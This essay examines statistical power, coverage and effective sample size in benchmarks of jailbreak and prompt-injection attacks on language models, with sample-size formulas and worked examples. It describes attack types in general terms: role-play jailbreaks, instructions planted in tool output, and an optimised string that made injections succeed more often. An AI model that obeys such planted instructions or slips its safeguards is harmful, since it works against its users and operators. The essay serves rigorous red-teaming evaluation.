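# Statistical Power and Coverage in Small Benchmarks of AI Attack Methods

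## What a benchmark of attacks measures, and what power and coverage mean

A benchmark of AI attacks is a set of test cases in which researchers try to make an AI model do something that its developers or operators meant to prevent. They use the results to compare attack methods and models, and to check whether a defence has helped. Many of these benchmarks are small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attack methods on 50 requests and three models. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, has 40 tasks.

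How far the results of an attack benchmark generalize depends on its statistical power and its coverage. Statistical power is the probability that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size between two methods. Coverage is the share of the relevant kinds of attack that the benchmark includes. A benchmark can be high in one and low in the other, and adding test cases can raise power without changing coverage.

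### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards and obtain output it would normally refuse to give. Prompt injection instead exploits the way an application built on a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and outside material such as web pages into one stream of text. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the model has no separate channels for data and instructions. An attacker who controls some of the data can therefore insert instructions into it. In a direct injection, the attacker writes as the user. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants text in an email, a document or a tool's output that the model reads while working for someone else.

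Jailbreaks and injections overlap, but neither category contains the other. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak by its target, the model's safety training, and an injection by its method, overriding the trusted instructions of an application or a user. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because no developer trains models to refuse such advice. A role-play trick that draws forbidden content from a model with no application instructions is only a jailbreak, because there are no trusted instructions for it to override.

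Scoring also differs for indirect injections, because the user's own task is legitimate. A model that refused everything would resist every attack but be useless. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes this point about AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents that checks the attacker's task and the user's task separately.

### The parts of a benchmark

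The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, has the usual parts of an attack benchmark. A *scenario* is one situation with one attacker goal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses 264 harmful requests as scenarios, 24 for each of 11 categories of harm. An *attack mechanism* is the route by which an attack works, such as role-play or encoded text, and an *attack method* is a procedure for producing attacks. The MLCommons team implemented 12 methods and assigned each to its dominant mechanism. They tested the attacks on eight *target models* with downloadable weights and collected one reply to each attack prompt, so the number of *attempts* was one.

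The *judge* decides whether an attack succeeded. MLCommons uses a group of language models whose verdicts it checked against human labels. Other benchmarks use human readers, or count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. When the target is an agent, some use a program that checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

Maple and colleagues treat harm and mechanism separately because an attacker can pursue one harmful goal through many mechanisms and use one mechanism for many goals. A benchmark's size therefore has several measures, including the numbers of goals, mechanisms, methods and models. The number of model replies is usually the largest figure and looks the most impressive, but it is a product of the others. Maple and colleagues call 24 requests per category a relatively small sample, no matter how many attack prompts they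 derive from those requests. This is one reason they withhold each model's results by category of harm.

### The attack success rate

The standard summary of a benchmark is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of scenarios in which the judge finds a success within a stated number of attempts. In the form that Nguyen and colleagues give, with $n$ scenarios and at most $K$ attempts at each,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \ \text{for some}\ t \le K_i\,\right], \qquad K_i \le K.$$

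Here $q_i$ is the goal of scenario $i$, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracket adds 1 to the sum if any attempt at the scenario succeeded. $K_i$ is the number of attempts made, which may be less than $K$ because testers often stop at the first success.

Suppose a method has up to three attempts at each of ten scenarios. It succeeds on the first attempt in two of them, on the third in one, and never in the other seven. Its ASR is 3 out of 10, or 30%, but only 3 of its 26 attempts succeeded, about 12%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" sounds like the second figure, the fraction of attacks that succeed, when it usually means the first, the fraction of goals that an attacker reached. A higher limit on attempts, $K$, makes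 success easier to reach, so an ASR is incomplete without its $K$.

Some large exercises count attempts. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3% of the time. If another set of attacks succeeded in 30% of scenarios, that wouldn't show it was ten times as effective, because the two rates count different things.

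### Three kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft start by asking what a hypothetical team can conclude if its new jailbreak method gets an ASR of 65% on a model, compared with 40% for an existing method.

The team can say that the new method succeeded more often in this test, because 65% is larger than 40%. This is a *descriptive* claim about a particular set of requests, replies and verdicts. The claim that the new method would also succeed more often on requests the team has not tried is *inferential*. It treats the two percentages as estimates of success rates on a wider set of requests, so it may be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The claim that the new method is the better attack is *evaluative*. It requires both the inference and an argument that success rate, measured in this way, is what "better" should mean.

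They compare this with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the standard one. The doctors want to know about future patients, not only the enrolled ones, so they need at least a test of statistical significance. Before calling the treatment superior, they would also ask about side effects and perhaps cost. For attack methods, the equivalent of cost is computation. Nguyen and colleagues observe that two methods with equal numbers of replies can differ greatly in how much computation they use, because some run auxiliary models or long optimisations before they produce a single prompt.

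What, then, is the larger quantity that an ASR estimates? Chouldechova and colleagues call it the attack success probability and define it by a *probabilistic threat model* with three components. The first is a criterion $s$ that fixes what truly counts as a success; the judge is only a working substitute for it. The second is a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of attacker goals, from which the benchmark's scenarios are supposed to be a sample. The third is a set of conditions, such as what the attacker knows and may do. For one attempt per goal, the attack success probability of a method against a given model is

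$$p = \Pr_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(y; q) = 1\,\right],$$

the chance that the reply $y$ meets the criterion when someone draws the goal $q$ at random from $\mathcal{D}$. A comparison of methods A and B is really a comparison of $p_A$ with $p_B$, and the two observed ASRs are evidence about it.

On this account, a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another fails this condition at any sample size. A benchmark has the same problem when it compares success rates across categories of harm without calibrating how hard the requests are. If the requests in one category happen to be easier, the gap in ASR may reflect only the choices of the people who wrote the requests.

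A test has *measurement validity* if it measures what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a published jailbreak study had classed as harmful under "Political Activities". Under OpenAI's usage policy, complying would have been a clear violation for one request, a borderline case for seven and no violation for two. A high success rate on those ten is therefore weak evidence of how well a model's safeguards hold.

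Benchmark builders leave the distribution of goals vague more often than any other component, and the inferential claim depends on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to statistics for tests of language models, treats a test's questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite population. This assumption makes the mathematics possible, but real scenario sets are seldom built that way. Maple and colleagues screened about 12,000 requests on 12 models. They kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two models, ranked them by how many models had replied safely, took the top 75 per category, and had two reviewers pick 24 that were short, direct and easy to transform. This is a sensible way to find requests on which an attack can make a difference, but, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge, it does not produce a random sample of each harm. The success rates therefore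 apply most safely to requests that would pass the same screening.

### Power

Even if the population is clear and the scenarios are a fair sample of it, the percentages depend partly on chance, because another sample would have given different ones. A significance test checks whether the observed difference is larger than chance would readily produce if the methods were equally good.

Such a test can go wrong in two ways: it can report a difference where none exists, or it can miss a difference that does exist. The probability of the first error is the *false-positive rate*, which researchers by convention set at 5%. *Power* is the probability of avoiding the second error. *NLPStatTest* (2020) gives the textbook definition, which is the probability that the test correctly rejects the hypothesis of no difference when a difference exists. A benchmark's power depends on how large the true difference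 is, so a design that would almost surely reveal a gap of 50 percentage points may be close to useless for a gap of 10.

It is often more convenient to start with a fixed number of cases and solve for the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that a design detects with a chosen power, usually 80%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as the sample-size calculation in reverse. The minimum detectable effect is most useful for interpreting null results. If it is 30 points and a benchmark shows no significant difference between two methods, a true difference of 20 points is still possible.

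Low power also makes positive results less reliable. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of experiments in language technology, found that underpowered comparisons were widespread and warned that statistically significant improvements from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect or even reverse its direction. This happens because only a large observed difference reaches significance in a small sample, so the significant differences are disproportionately those inflated by chance.

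Research on attacks has paid little attention to any of this. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed three years of papers that report ASRs for jailbreaks, and by its count about 5% included a statistical test that addressed variation in the ASR. Nguyen and colleagues are unusual in stating explicitly that they do not claim their differences are statistically significant.

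### Coverage

Power depends on the number of cases and how much they vary, but not on what the cases are, as long as they come from the population in question. Coverage, by contrast, is the share of a given list of attack types that the benchmark includes.

Coverage depends on the list of attack types used to measure it. MLCommons sorts single-prompt jailbreaks into eight categories and, more finely, into 17 mechanisms. Its benchmark has 12 methods, with at least one in every category, so it covers all eight. But each method is assigned to one mechanism, so the benchmark can cover at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms, or 71%. The team then left one method out of the analysis because the judge could not handle it. That method was the only one in its category, so the published success rates cover seven of the eight categories. A stricter measure counts *cells*, which are combinations such as one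 mechanism aimed at one kind of goal. Even benchmarks with hundreds of cases can cover few cells. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found that three well-known benchmarks together fill at most a quarter of a 24-cell grid.

A benchmark can have high power and low coverage, or the reverse. In a benchmark of 1,000 rewordings of one successful attack, a single changed verdict moves the ASR by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the result is a precise estimate of how often that attack works across phrasings. But a model trained to resist that attack might score close to zero and still be vulnerable to a different one. A benchmark of 24 attacks that have little in common has some chance of revealing weaknesses that the 1,000 rewordings could never expose. However, one changed verdict moves its ASR by more than four points, so the overall rate is imprecise and a comparison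 of two methods is even less precise.

Damianakis and Psounis give a reason to expect that rewording alone will not close the gap. They conjecture that the space of prompt injections is made up of separate regions, one for each way of constructing an attack, and that paraphrasing an attack rarely moves it into another region. The way attack texts cluster partly supports this. If they are right, adding more variants of familiar attacks will not make a benchmark a broad test.

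### A benchmark of 24 scenarios

Most real benchmarks lie between these extremes. A small invented benchmark can illustrate the trade-offs. It has 24 scenarios, six for each of four mechanisms: persuasion, role-play, disguised text, and instructions planted in a tool's output. Each scenario fixes the attacker's goal and the mechanism. Two attack methods, A and B, each produce one attack per scenario, and the testers run every attack once against each of three target models. That makes 24 × 2 × 3 = 144 runs, 72 for each method. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes.

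Methods A and B both work through all four mechanisms, so the design can separate a difference between the methods from a difference between mechanisms such as persuasion and disguised text. The MLCommons design does not allow that separation, because each of its methods belongs to one mechanism.

People might put quite different questions to these 144 runs, and the amount of relevant evidence changes with the question.

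| Question | What the benchmark has to offer |
|---|---|
| Did A succeed more often than B in this test? | 72 runs per method |
| Would A succeed more often on new scenarios of the same four kinds, against the same models? | 24 scenarios |
| Would A's lead carry over to other models? | 3 models |
| Does A's lead change with the mechanism (an *interaction*)? | 6 scenarios per mechanism |
| Would A lead under mechanisms that the benchmark leaves out? | 4 mechanisms |
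| How much of the known range of attacks did the test include? | 4 mechanisms, set against a list from elsewhere |
| If a mechanism never succeeded against one model, is that model safe from it? | 6 scenarios, each tried once with each method |
| Is A the better attack? | The answers above, and a view of what "better" means |

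## How many scenarios it takes to tell two attack methods apart

The number of scenarios needed to compare two attack methods depends mainly on how far apart their true success rates are. A gap of 90% against 50% can be detected reliably with about 20 scenarios, while a gap of five percentage points can take more than a thousand. The standard calculations assume that scenarios are drawn independently from the population of interest, so a benchmark full of near-duplicates needs more scenarios than the calculated number.

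### The formula for two separate samples

Suppose testers try method A on $n$ scenarios and method B on another $n$, drawn separately from the same population. Each attempt succeeds or fails, and the true success rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$.

A single outcome with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$. This is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is 50%. Averaging $n$ independent outcomes divides the variance by $n$, and the variances of two independent averages add up. The standard error of the observed gap, roughly its typical distance from the true gap, is therefore

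$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

A two-sided 5% test looks for a difference in either direction and reports one when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap scatters around the true gap in roughly a bell curve. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short half the time, and the power would be only 50%. To raise the power to 80%, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors further from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The true gap must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for $n$ gives

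$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,\left[\,p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\,\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2},$$

where $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ comes from the false-positive rate $\alpha$ and $z_{\beta}=0.84$ from the accepted chance $\beta$ of missing the difference. In words, the number of scenarios per method is 7.85 (the square of 2.80, before rounding) times the sum of the two variances, divided by the square of the gap.

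For rates of 40% and 60%, the variances add up to 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and the squared gap is 0.04. Their ratio is 12, and 12 × 7.85 is about 94.2, so each method needs 95 scenarios. Each method needs 385 scenarios for 40% against 50%, and about 1,530 for 40% against 45%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of scenarios because the formula divides by the gap squared. The hypothetical team described by Chouldechova and colleagues, with rates of 65% and 40%, would need 59 scenarios per method if those were the true rates.

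### What benchmarks of common sizes can detect

Few attack benchmarks are large enough to detect small differences between attack methods. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) found that commonly used jailbreak datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often cut them to 40, 50, 100 or 159. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang et al., 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak studies, at least seven of which used a 50-request subset of AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests.

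When both success rates are near 50%, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of $2.80\sqrt{0.5/n}$. The table lists this effect for several real benchmark sizes, along with the power to detect a true gap of 10 points. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the sizes of StrongREJECT and HarmBench, two other collections of harmful requests.

| Scenarios per method | A benchmark of this size | Minimum detectable effect | Power for a 10-point gap |
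|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues; common AdvBench subsets | 28.0 points | 17% |
| 100 | A larger AdvBench subset | 19.8 points | 29% |
| 200 | GuidedBench | 14.0 points | 52% |
| 313 | StrongREJECT | 11.2 points | 71% |
| 400 | HarmBench | 9.9 points | 81% |
| 520 | AdvBench | 8.7 points | 90% |

These figures apply when the two methods are tested on separate samples, each outcome is yes or no, and only one comparison is made. Comparing many pairs of methods requires a stricter significance threshold, and therefore more scenarios.

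An observed gap smaller than the one in the third column can still be significant. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests in which models answer questions about videos, explains that researchers can still find effects below the minimum detectable effect, but miss them more often than the chosen power allows. With 50 scenarios per method, an observed gap of about 20 points is enough for significance. The test detects a true gap of 20 points about half the time and a true gap of 28 points 80% of the time. If the true gap is only 10 points, the test detects it 17% of the time, and every significant result then shows a gap about twice the real one or larger.

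Beyer and colleagues give an example in which 75 of 150 prompts succeed, so the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. They also report that key results of a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive at the 5% level on public datasets alone. Guan and colleagues had larger internal datasets, which most academic researchers lack.

Samples are usually small because running attacks takes so much compute. By Beyer and colleagues' count, the optimisation attack GCG takes 256,000 forward passes through the target model for one prompt at its default settings, so running it on all of AdvBench would take about 133 million. They concede that small datasets make research faster and cheaper, and that 50 prompts can be enough to show that an attack works if its effect is large. By the formula, distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 50% one takes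 only about 17 scenarios per method, though the bell-curve approximation is rough at that size. A paper whose attack nearly always succeeds where earlier ones often failed may therefore need no more than 50 prompts, but one that claims to beat a strong competitor by eight points needs several hundred.

When each paper uses a different subset, researchers who want a fair comparison must rerun the earlier methods on their own subset. Beyer and colleagues point out that this passes the work one team saved on to the next. Success rates published on two different subsets also come from separate samples, so comparing them loses the main statistical advantage of a shared benchmark.

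### Running both methods on the same scenarios

That advantage comes from pairing. Some scenarios are easy for almost any attack and others are hard for all of them. If A and B are tested on different scenarios, one may get an easier set by luck, and the formula for separate samples has to allow for this. Testing both on the same scenarios largely removes this luck from the difference between them.

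Miller gives a sample-size formula for paired comparisons. Miller applies it to two models that answer the same questions, and it works equally well for two attack methods run on the same scenarios against one model:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gap to be detected. The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the methods' chances of success varies from scenario to scenario. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the methods' success probabilities on a given scenario, $\omega^2$ is the variance of $x_A - x_B$. When the methods find the same scenarios easy, the two probabilities rise and fall together, so their difference varies less and the comparison needs fewer scenarios. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the chance variation that remains when someone repeats the same method on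 the same scenario. Testers can shrink them by running each method $K_A$ or $K_B$ times per scenario and averaging the results. (This is a different use of repetition from the attempt limit in an ASR.)

In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of runs from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7.5. Further runs would help little, because $\omega^2$ depends on the choice of scenarios and repeating them doesn't reduce it. In another example, Miller sets the chance variation to zero and $\omega^2$ to 1/9, and finds that detecting a gap of three points takes 969 questions. Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, but that correlation gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727 questions. The advice to use around 1,000 questions for gaps of this size still roughly holds after the correction.

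For yes-or-no outcomes with one run per scenario, the formula becomes simpler. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, writes the variance of the paired difference as

$$\sigma_D^2 = p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)-2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' outcomes on the same scenario. The required number is then $7.85\,\sigma_D^2/\delta^2$. With $\rho=0$ this is the two-proportion formula again. With $\rho=0.5$, telling 40% from 50% takes 193 scenarios, each run with both methods. Separate samples would take 385 for each method, or 770 scenarios in all.

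Kotawala compared 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard of ability tests and found that pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula in this comparison to Miller, but Miller's formula assumes pairing.) Comparisons of attack methods may benefit less from pairing. Two models given the same mathematics problems tend to fail on the same hard ones, but a persuasion attack and a disguised-text attack may succeed on different requests. If one method tends to succeed where the other fails, their results are negatively correlated, and a paired comparison needs more scenarios than two separate samples would.

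Users of common sample-size calculators can easily plan a benchmark with about half the scenarios it needs. In Kotawala's example, with success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, the correct sample size is 1,028 paired cases. Three of five widely used formulas and tools give 515 if the user multiplies their output by $1-\rho$ to account for pairing. This is too low because the output includes the variance of only one sample, while the variance of a difference depends on both.

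There is a still simpler version for planning, based on how often the methods disagree. Score each scenario +1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds and 0 if the outcome is the same for both. If $d$ is the share of scenarios on which the methods disagree, the variance of this score is $d-\delta^2$, which is never more than $d$. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, use this to bound the minimum detectable effect:

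$$\delta^* \le (z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\sqrt{d/n}.$$

With 10% disagreement, the bound is 8.9 points for 100 cases and 4.0 points for 500. Zhuang and colleagues wrote the bound for comparing a language model with a compressed copy of itself, and the two give the same answer most of the time. Two attack methods will usually disagree more often. At 30% disagreement, the minimum detectable effect is about 22 points with 50 shared scenarios and about 11 with 200, compared with about 28 and 14 for separate samples.

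A designer can estimate $d$ from a small pilot and then check it against the finished data, provided the testers kept the outcome of each scenario. Zhuang and colleagues had not, so they could not run the paired test they recommend. Anyone reanalysing an attack paper that reports only two overall success rates has the same problem. Such a paper could fix this by also reporting the number of scenarios in which only the first method succeeded and the number in which only the second did.

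### McNemar's test and the 24-scenario benchmark

McNemar's test is the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. It uses only the scenarios on which the methods disagree. A scenario in which both succeed, or both fail, does not help to show which of them is better. Let $b$ be the number of scenarios in which only A succeeds and $c$ the number in which only B succeeds. For large samples the test statistic is

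$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}},$$

and a value beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. For small samples there is an exact version. If the methods are equally good, each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin, so the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one follows from the binomial distribution.

In the invented benchmark from the previous section, methods A and B each attack the same 24 scenarios on one target model. If the methods disagree on five scenarios and A wins all five, the two-sided p-value is $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$, just above the 5% threshold for significance. Six wins out of six give 3.1%. The exact test therefore needs at least six disagreements, and if there are only six, all must favor the same method. With nine or more, some can go the other way. The split must be at least 8 to 1 for nine disagreements, 10 to 2 for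 twelve, and 15 to 5 for twenty.

If the methods disagree on 30% of scenarios in the wider population and A wins every disagreement, A's true lead is 30 points. A sample of 24 scenarios then produces 7.2 disagreements on average, and the probability of at least six is 77%. This probability is the power of the test, and it is slightly below the conventional 80% even under the most favourable assumption, that B never wins. If A alone succeeds in 35% of scenarios and B alone in 5%, the lead is still 30 points but the power falls to about 58%. With a lead of 20 points, the power is only 34%, even if A wins every disagreement.

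So 24 scenarios can show that one method is far better than another on this model, but they provide almost no information about leads of 10 points. Pairing still helps a great deal, since two separate samples of 24 would have a minimum detectable effect of about 40 points.

The exact test itself causes some of the lost power. With six disagreements, a 6–0 split has a p-value of 3.1% and a 5–1 split has one of 21.9%, with nothing in between, so the test cannot use its full 5% allowance for false positives. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that the exact test's false-positive rate averaged only 0.9% over a wide range of situations with 10 to 30 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split at each end of the distribution. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in any of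 the 9,595 situations they examined, though this is not mathematically guaranteed. With the mid-p version, a 5–0 split is significant, and the power in the first example rises from 77% to 89%.

Fagerland and colleagues also give the number of pairs needed for 80% power, averaged over several combinations of success rates. A gap of 35 points required 27 pairs with the exact test and 24 with mid-p, a gap of 25 points required 49 and 43, and a gap of 15 points required 113 and 104. They warn against planning a study from these averages, because the number needed depends heavily on the success rates and on how closely the outcomes agree.

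This is why, for a benchmark of fixed size, more disagreement makes a given gap harder to detect, even though disagreements are the only evidence about which method is better. A lead of six scenarios is significant if the disagreements split 6–0 but far from significant if they split 23–17. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents respect the limits of their authorisation, publishes its minimum detectable effect for each possible number of disagreements. The effect is about 18.5 points with 10 disagreements and 42.4 points with 45. The results tables also mark differences that are significant but smaller than the minimum detectable effect, so that readers can treat their size with caution. None of the attack benchmarks discussed so far provides this much information.

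### Error bars in small samples

All of these calculations except the exact and mid-p tests assume that an average of yes-or-no outcomes follows a bell curve. The central limit theorem justifies this for large samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual error bars are too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred cases.

The usual 95% interval fails most clearly when every attack succeeds or none does. The estimated variance $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})$ is then zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as if the result were certain. Rates near 0 or 100% cause a milder version of this problem. If 2 of 24 attacks succeed, the interval runs from −3% to 19%, which includes impossible negative rates and probably stops too low at the upper end.

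Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 cases, 95% intervals based on the bell curve contained it only 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. In simulations of two models answering the same questions, both kinds of interval again contained the true value much less often than they should have when the samples were small.

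Two alternatives, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval, did well for a single success rate. The Wilson interval contains every candidate value of the true rate that fits the data, given the variance that value implies. For 2 successes in 24 it runs from 2% to 26%. The Bayesian interval is based on a prior that makes all success rates equally likely. After $S$ successes in $n$ cases, the updated distribution is $\mathrm{Beta}(1+S,\,1+n-S)$, and the interval is its middle 95%. For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that also estimates the correlation between the two sets of outcomes. It takes more work to set up, but the computation it needs is trivial compared with running the attacks.

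The choice of interval method makes little difference to an attack benchmark with 100 scenarios. An interval that is right 92.5% of the time would need to be only about 10% wider to reach 95%, and the simulations included many rates close to 0 or 100%, where the bell curve fits worst. A benchmark of this size is imprecise mainly because it is small, and a better interval describes that imprecision more accurately without reducing it. With 24 scenarios, or six in a category, the choice of method can determine whether a difference appears significant.

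### GuidedBench's 200 cases

GuidedBench (Huang et al.) states that 200 cases give more than 90% power in pairwise comparisons, given that gaps between jailbreak methods typically exceed 10 points. This seems to conflict with the table above. For two separate samples of yes-or-no outcomes near 50%, 200 cases per method give only 52% power to detect a 10-point gap, and reaching 90% would take about 525 cases per method.

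Their evidence is a bootstrap analysis in which they drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, from 10 to 200 cases, and measured the width of the 95% interval for each method's score. At 200 cases, the average width was 6.21 points, less than half the width of about 13.9 points for a yes-or-no success rate of 50%.

The discrepancy comes from the kind of data. For each harmful request, GuidedBench lists the things that a useful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, and scores a reply by the share of them that the judge finds in it. These partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average. The averages were also low, ranging from 0.35% to 29.45% across the ten methods on the main set of 180 requests, and even yes-or-no outcomes vary less at such averages than at averages near 50%.

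An interval 6.21 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22 per case, compared with 0.50 for yes-or-no outcomes at a 50% success rate. With a standard deviation of 0.22, the standard error of the gap between two methods is about 2.2 points, and the power to detect a 10-point gap is above 99%. The claim is therefore correct for a typical pair of methods under GuidedBench's own scoring. It does not hold for other benchmarks of 200 cases, most of which score each case as a success or failure, often with much higher success rates.

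It also needs some qualification within GuidedBench. The average width includes methods that hardly ever succeeded, which have very narrow intervals, so the methods with the highest scores are less precisely measured than 6.21 points suggests. And gaps above 10 points are less typical than Huang and colleagues say. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten average scores, 22 differ by more than 10 points, and the largest gap between neighbours in the ranking is 6.5. (Four of the methods ran on only two of the five target models, so even these averages are not strictly comparable.)

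Huang and colleagues also argue that 200 cases are enough because the interval narrows slowly beyond 100. But the width of such an interval always shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, whatever the variance. Doubling the sample removes about 29% of the width, whether the step is from 100 to 200 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The flattening curve shows that each further gain in precision takes more cases. Whether 200 are enough depends on the size of the gap that someone wants to detect.

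### When attacks rarely succeed

Low success rates helped GuidedBench, but they can also make a comparison harder. A fixed gap in percentage points is easier to detect when rates are low, because the variance is smaller. Telling 5% from 15% takes 138 scenarios per method, while telling 40% from 50% takes 385. But when success is rare, a gap of 10 points may be impossible, and the interesting question is often whether one rate is half the other. Detecting a fall by half takes 79 scenarios per method if the starting rate is 40%, 432 if it is 10%, and 4,670 if it is 1%. As the starting rate $p$ falls, the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to $p$ but the squared gap shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, so the required number of scenarios grows roughly as $1/p$.

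Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight evaluation suites to see whether they could detect a fall in the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%, which might be the difference between an old model and a safer new one. For 80% power, a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 3,679 prompts per model, and a two-sided test needs about 4,670. None of the suites is that large. In Kaur's simulations, with 8,000 repetitions for each setting and a 5% false-positive rate, AdvBench's 520 prompts gave 22.6% power and HarmBench's 400 gave 18.7%. The highest power was 59.3%, for a suite of 2,100 questions. When the starting rate was 8%, half of the suites had adequate power to detect a fall to 4%.

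The audit used only the number of prompts in each suite. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to all eight suites, although one measures needless refusals of safe requests and another consists of multiple-choice questions about safety. The percentages therefore describe what a test of a given size could do at an assumed rate, and they do not rank the suites by quality. Kaur compared models, whereas an attack benchmark usually compares methods, but the arithmetic is the same. If one attack method succeeds 1% of the time and another 0.5%, a two-sided test with separate samples needs the same 4,670 scenarios per method.

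Pairing would reduce that number, but it would still be larger than every benchmark in the table. In the best case, the weaker method succeeds only in scenarios where the stronger one does too, and the methods disagree on 0.5% of scenarios. A set of 520 would then produce 2.6 disagreements on average, but the exact test needs at least six to reach significance. Reaching 80% power would take about 1,600 scenarios.

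## Why many test cases can hold little independent evidence

Test cases that resemble one another tend to succeed or fail together, so a benchmark with 1,000 cases may be no more precise than one with 100 unrelated cases. Its *effective sample size* is then 100. The effective sample size depends on how many cases share a template, an attacker's goal or a user's task, and on how strongly the shared element affects the outcome. The sample-size formulas in the previous section assume independent cases, so they apply to the effective sample size rather than the raw count.

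### How test cases become correlated

Varying an existing attack scenario takes less work than writing a new one. As Kaur points out, benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others.

Benchmarks of agents often multiply a small set of attacker goals in the same way. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 cases in which planted text tries to corrupt a task the agent is already doing, for example by inflating a refund. Each case fixes the user's task, the attacker and the harmful outcome. For each case, the researchers wrote up to 18 texts that argue for this outcome on different grounds, and one that combines several grounds. This produced 1,433 attacks, or 7,165 runs on five models, but the attacks aim at only 90 harmful outcomes.

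Test cases that share a user task can also have correlated results. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded much more often when the user let the content the agent read determine the action than when the user named the action. All the attacks tested under one such open-ended request therefore share an advantage.

Sometimes test cases are linked because the same attack succeeds in many of them. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model to write short strings that make planted instructions more effective. A single string of apparently meaningless words succeeded in 70 of 949 test cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so those 70 successes are evidence of only one weakness.

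Repeated attempts at one scenario provide the least independent evidence, especially when each attempt builds on the last. If an expert sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

### The design effect

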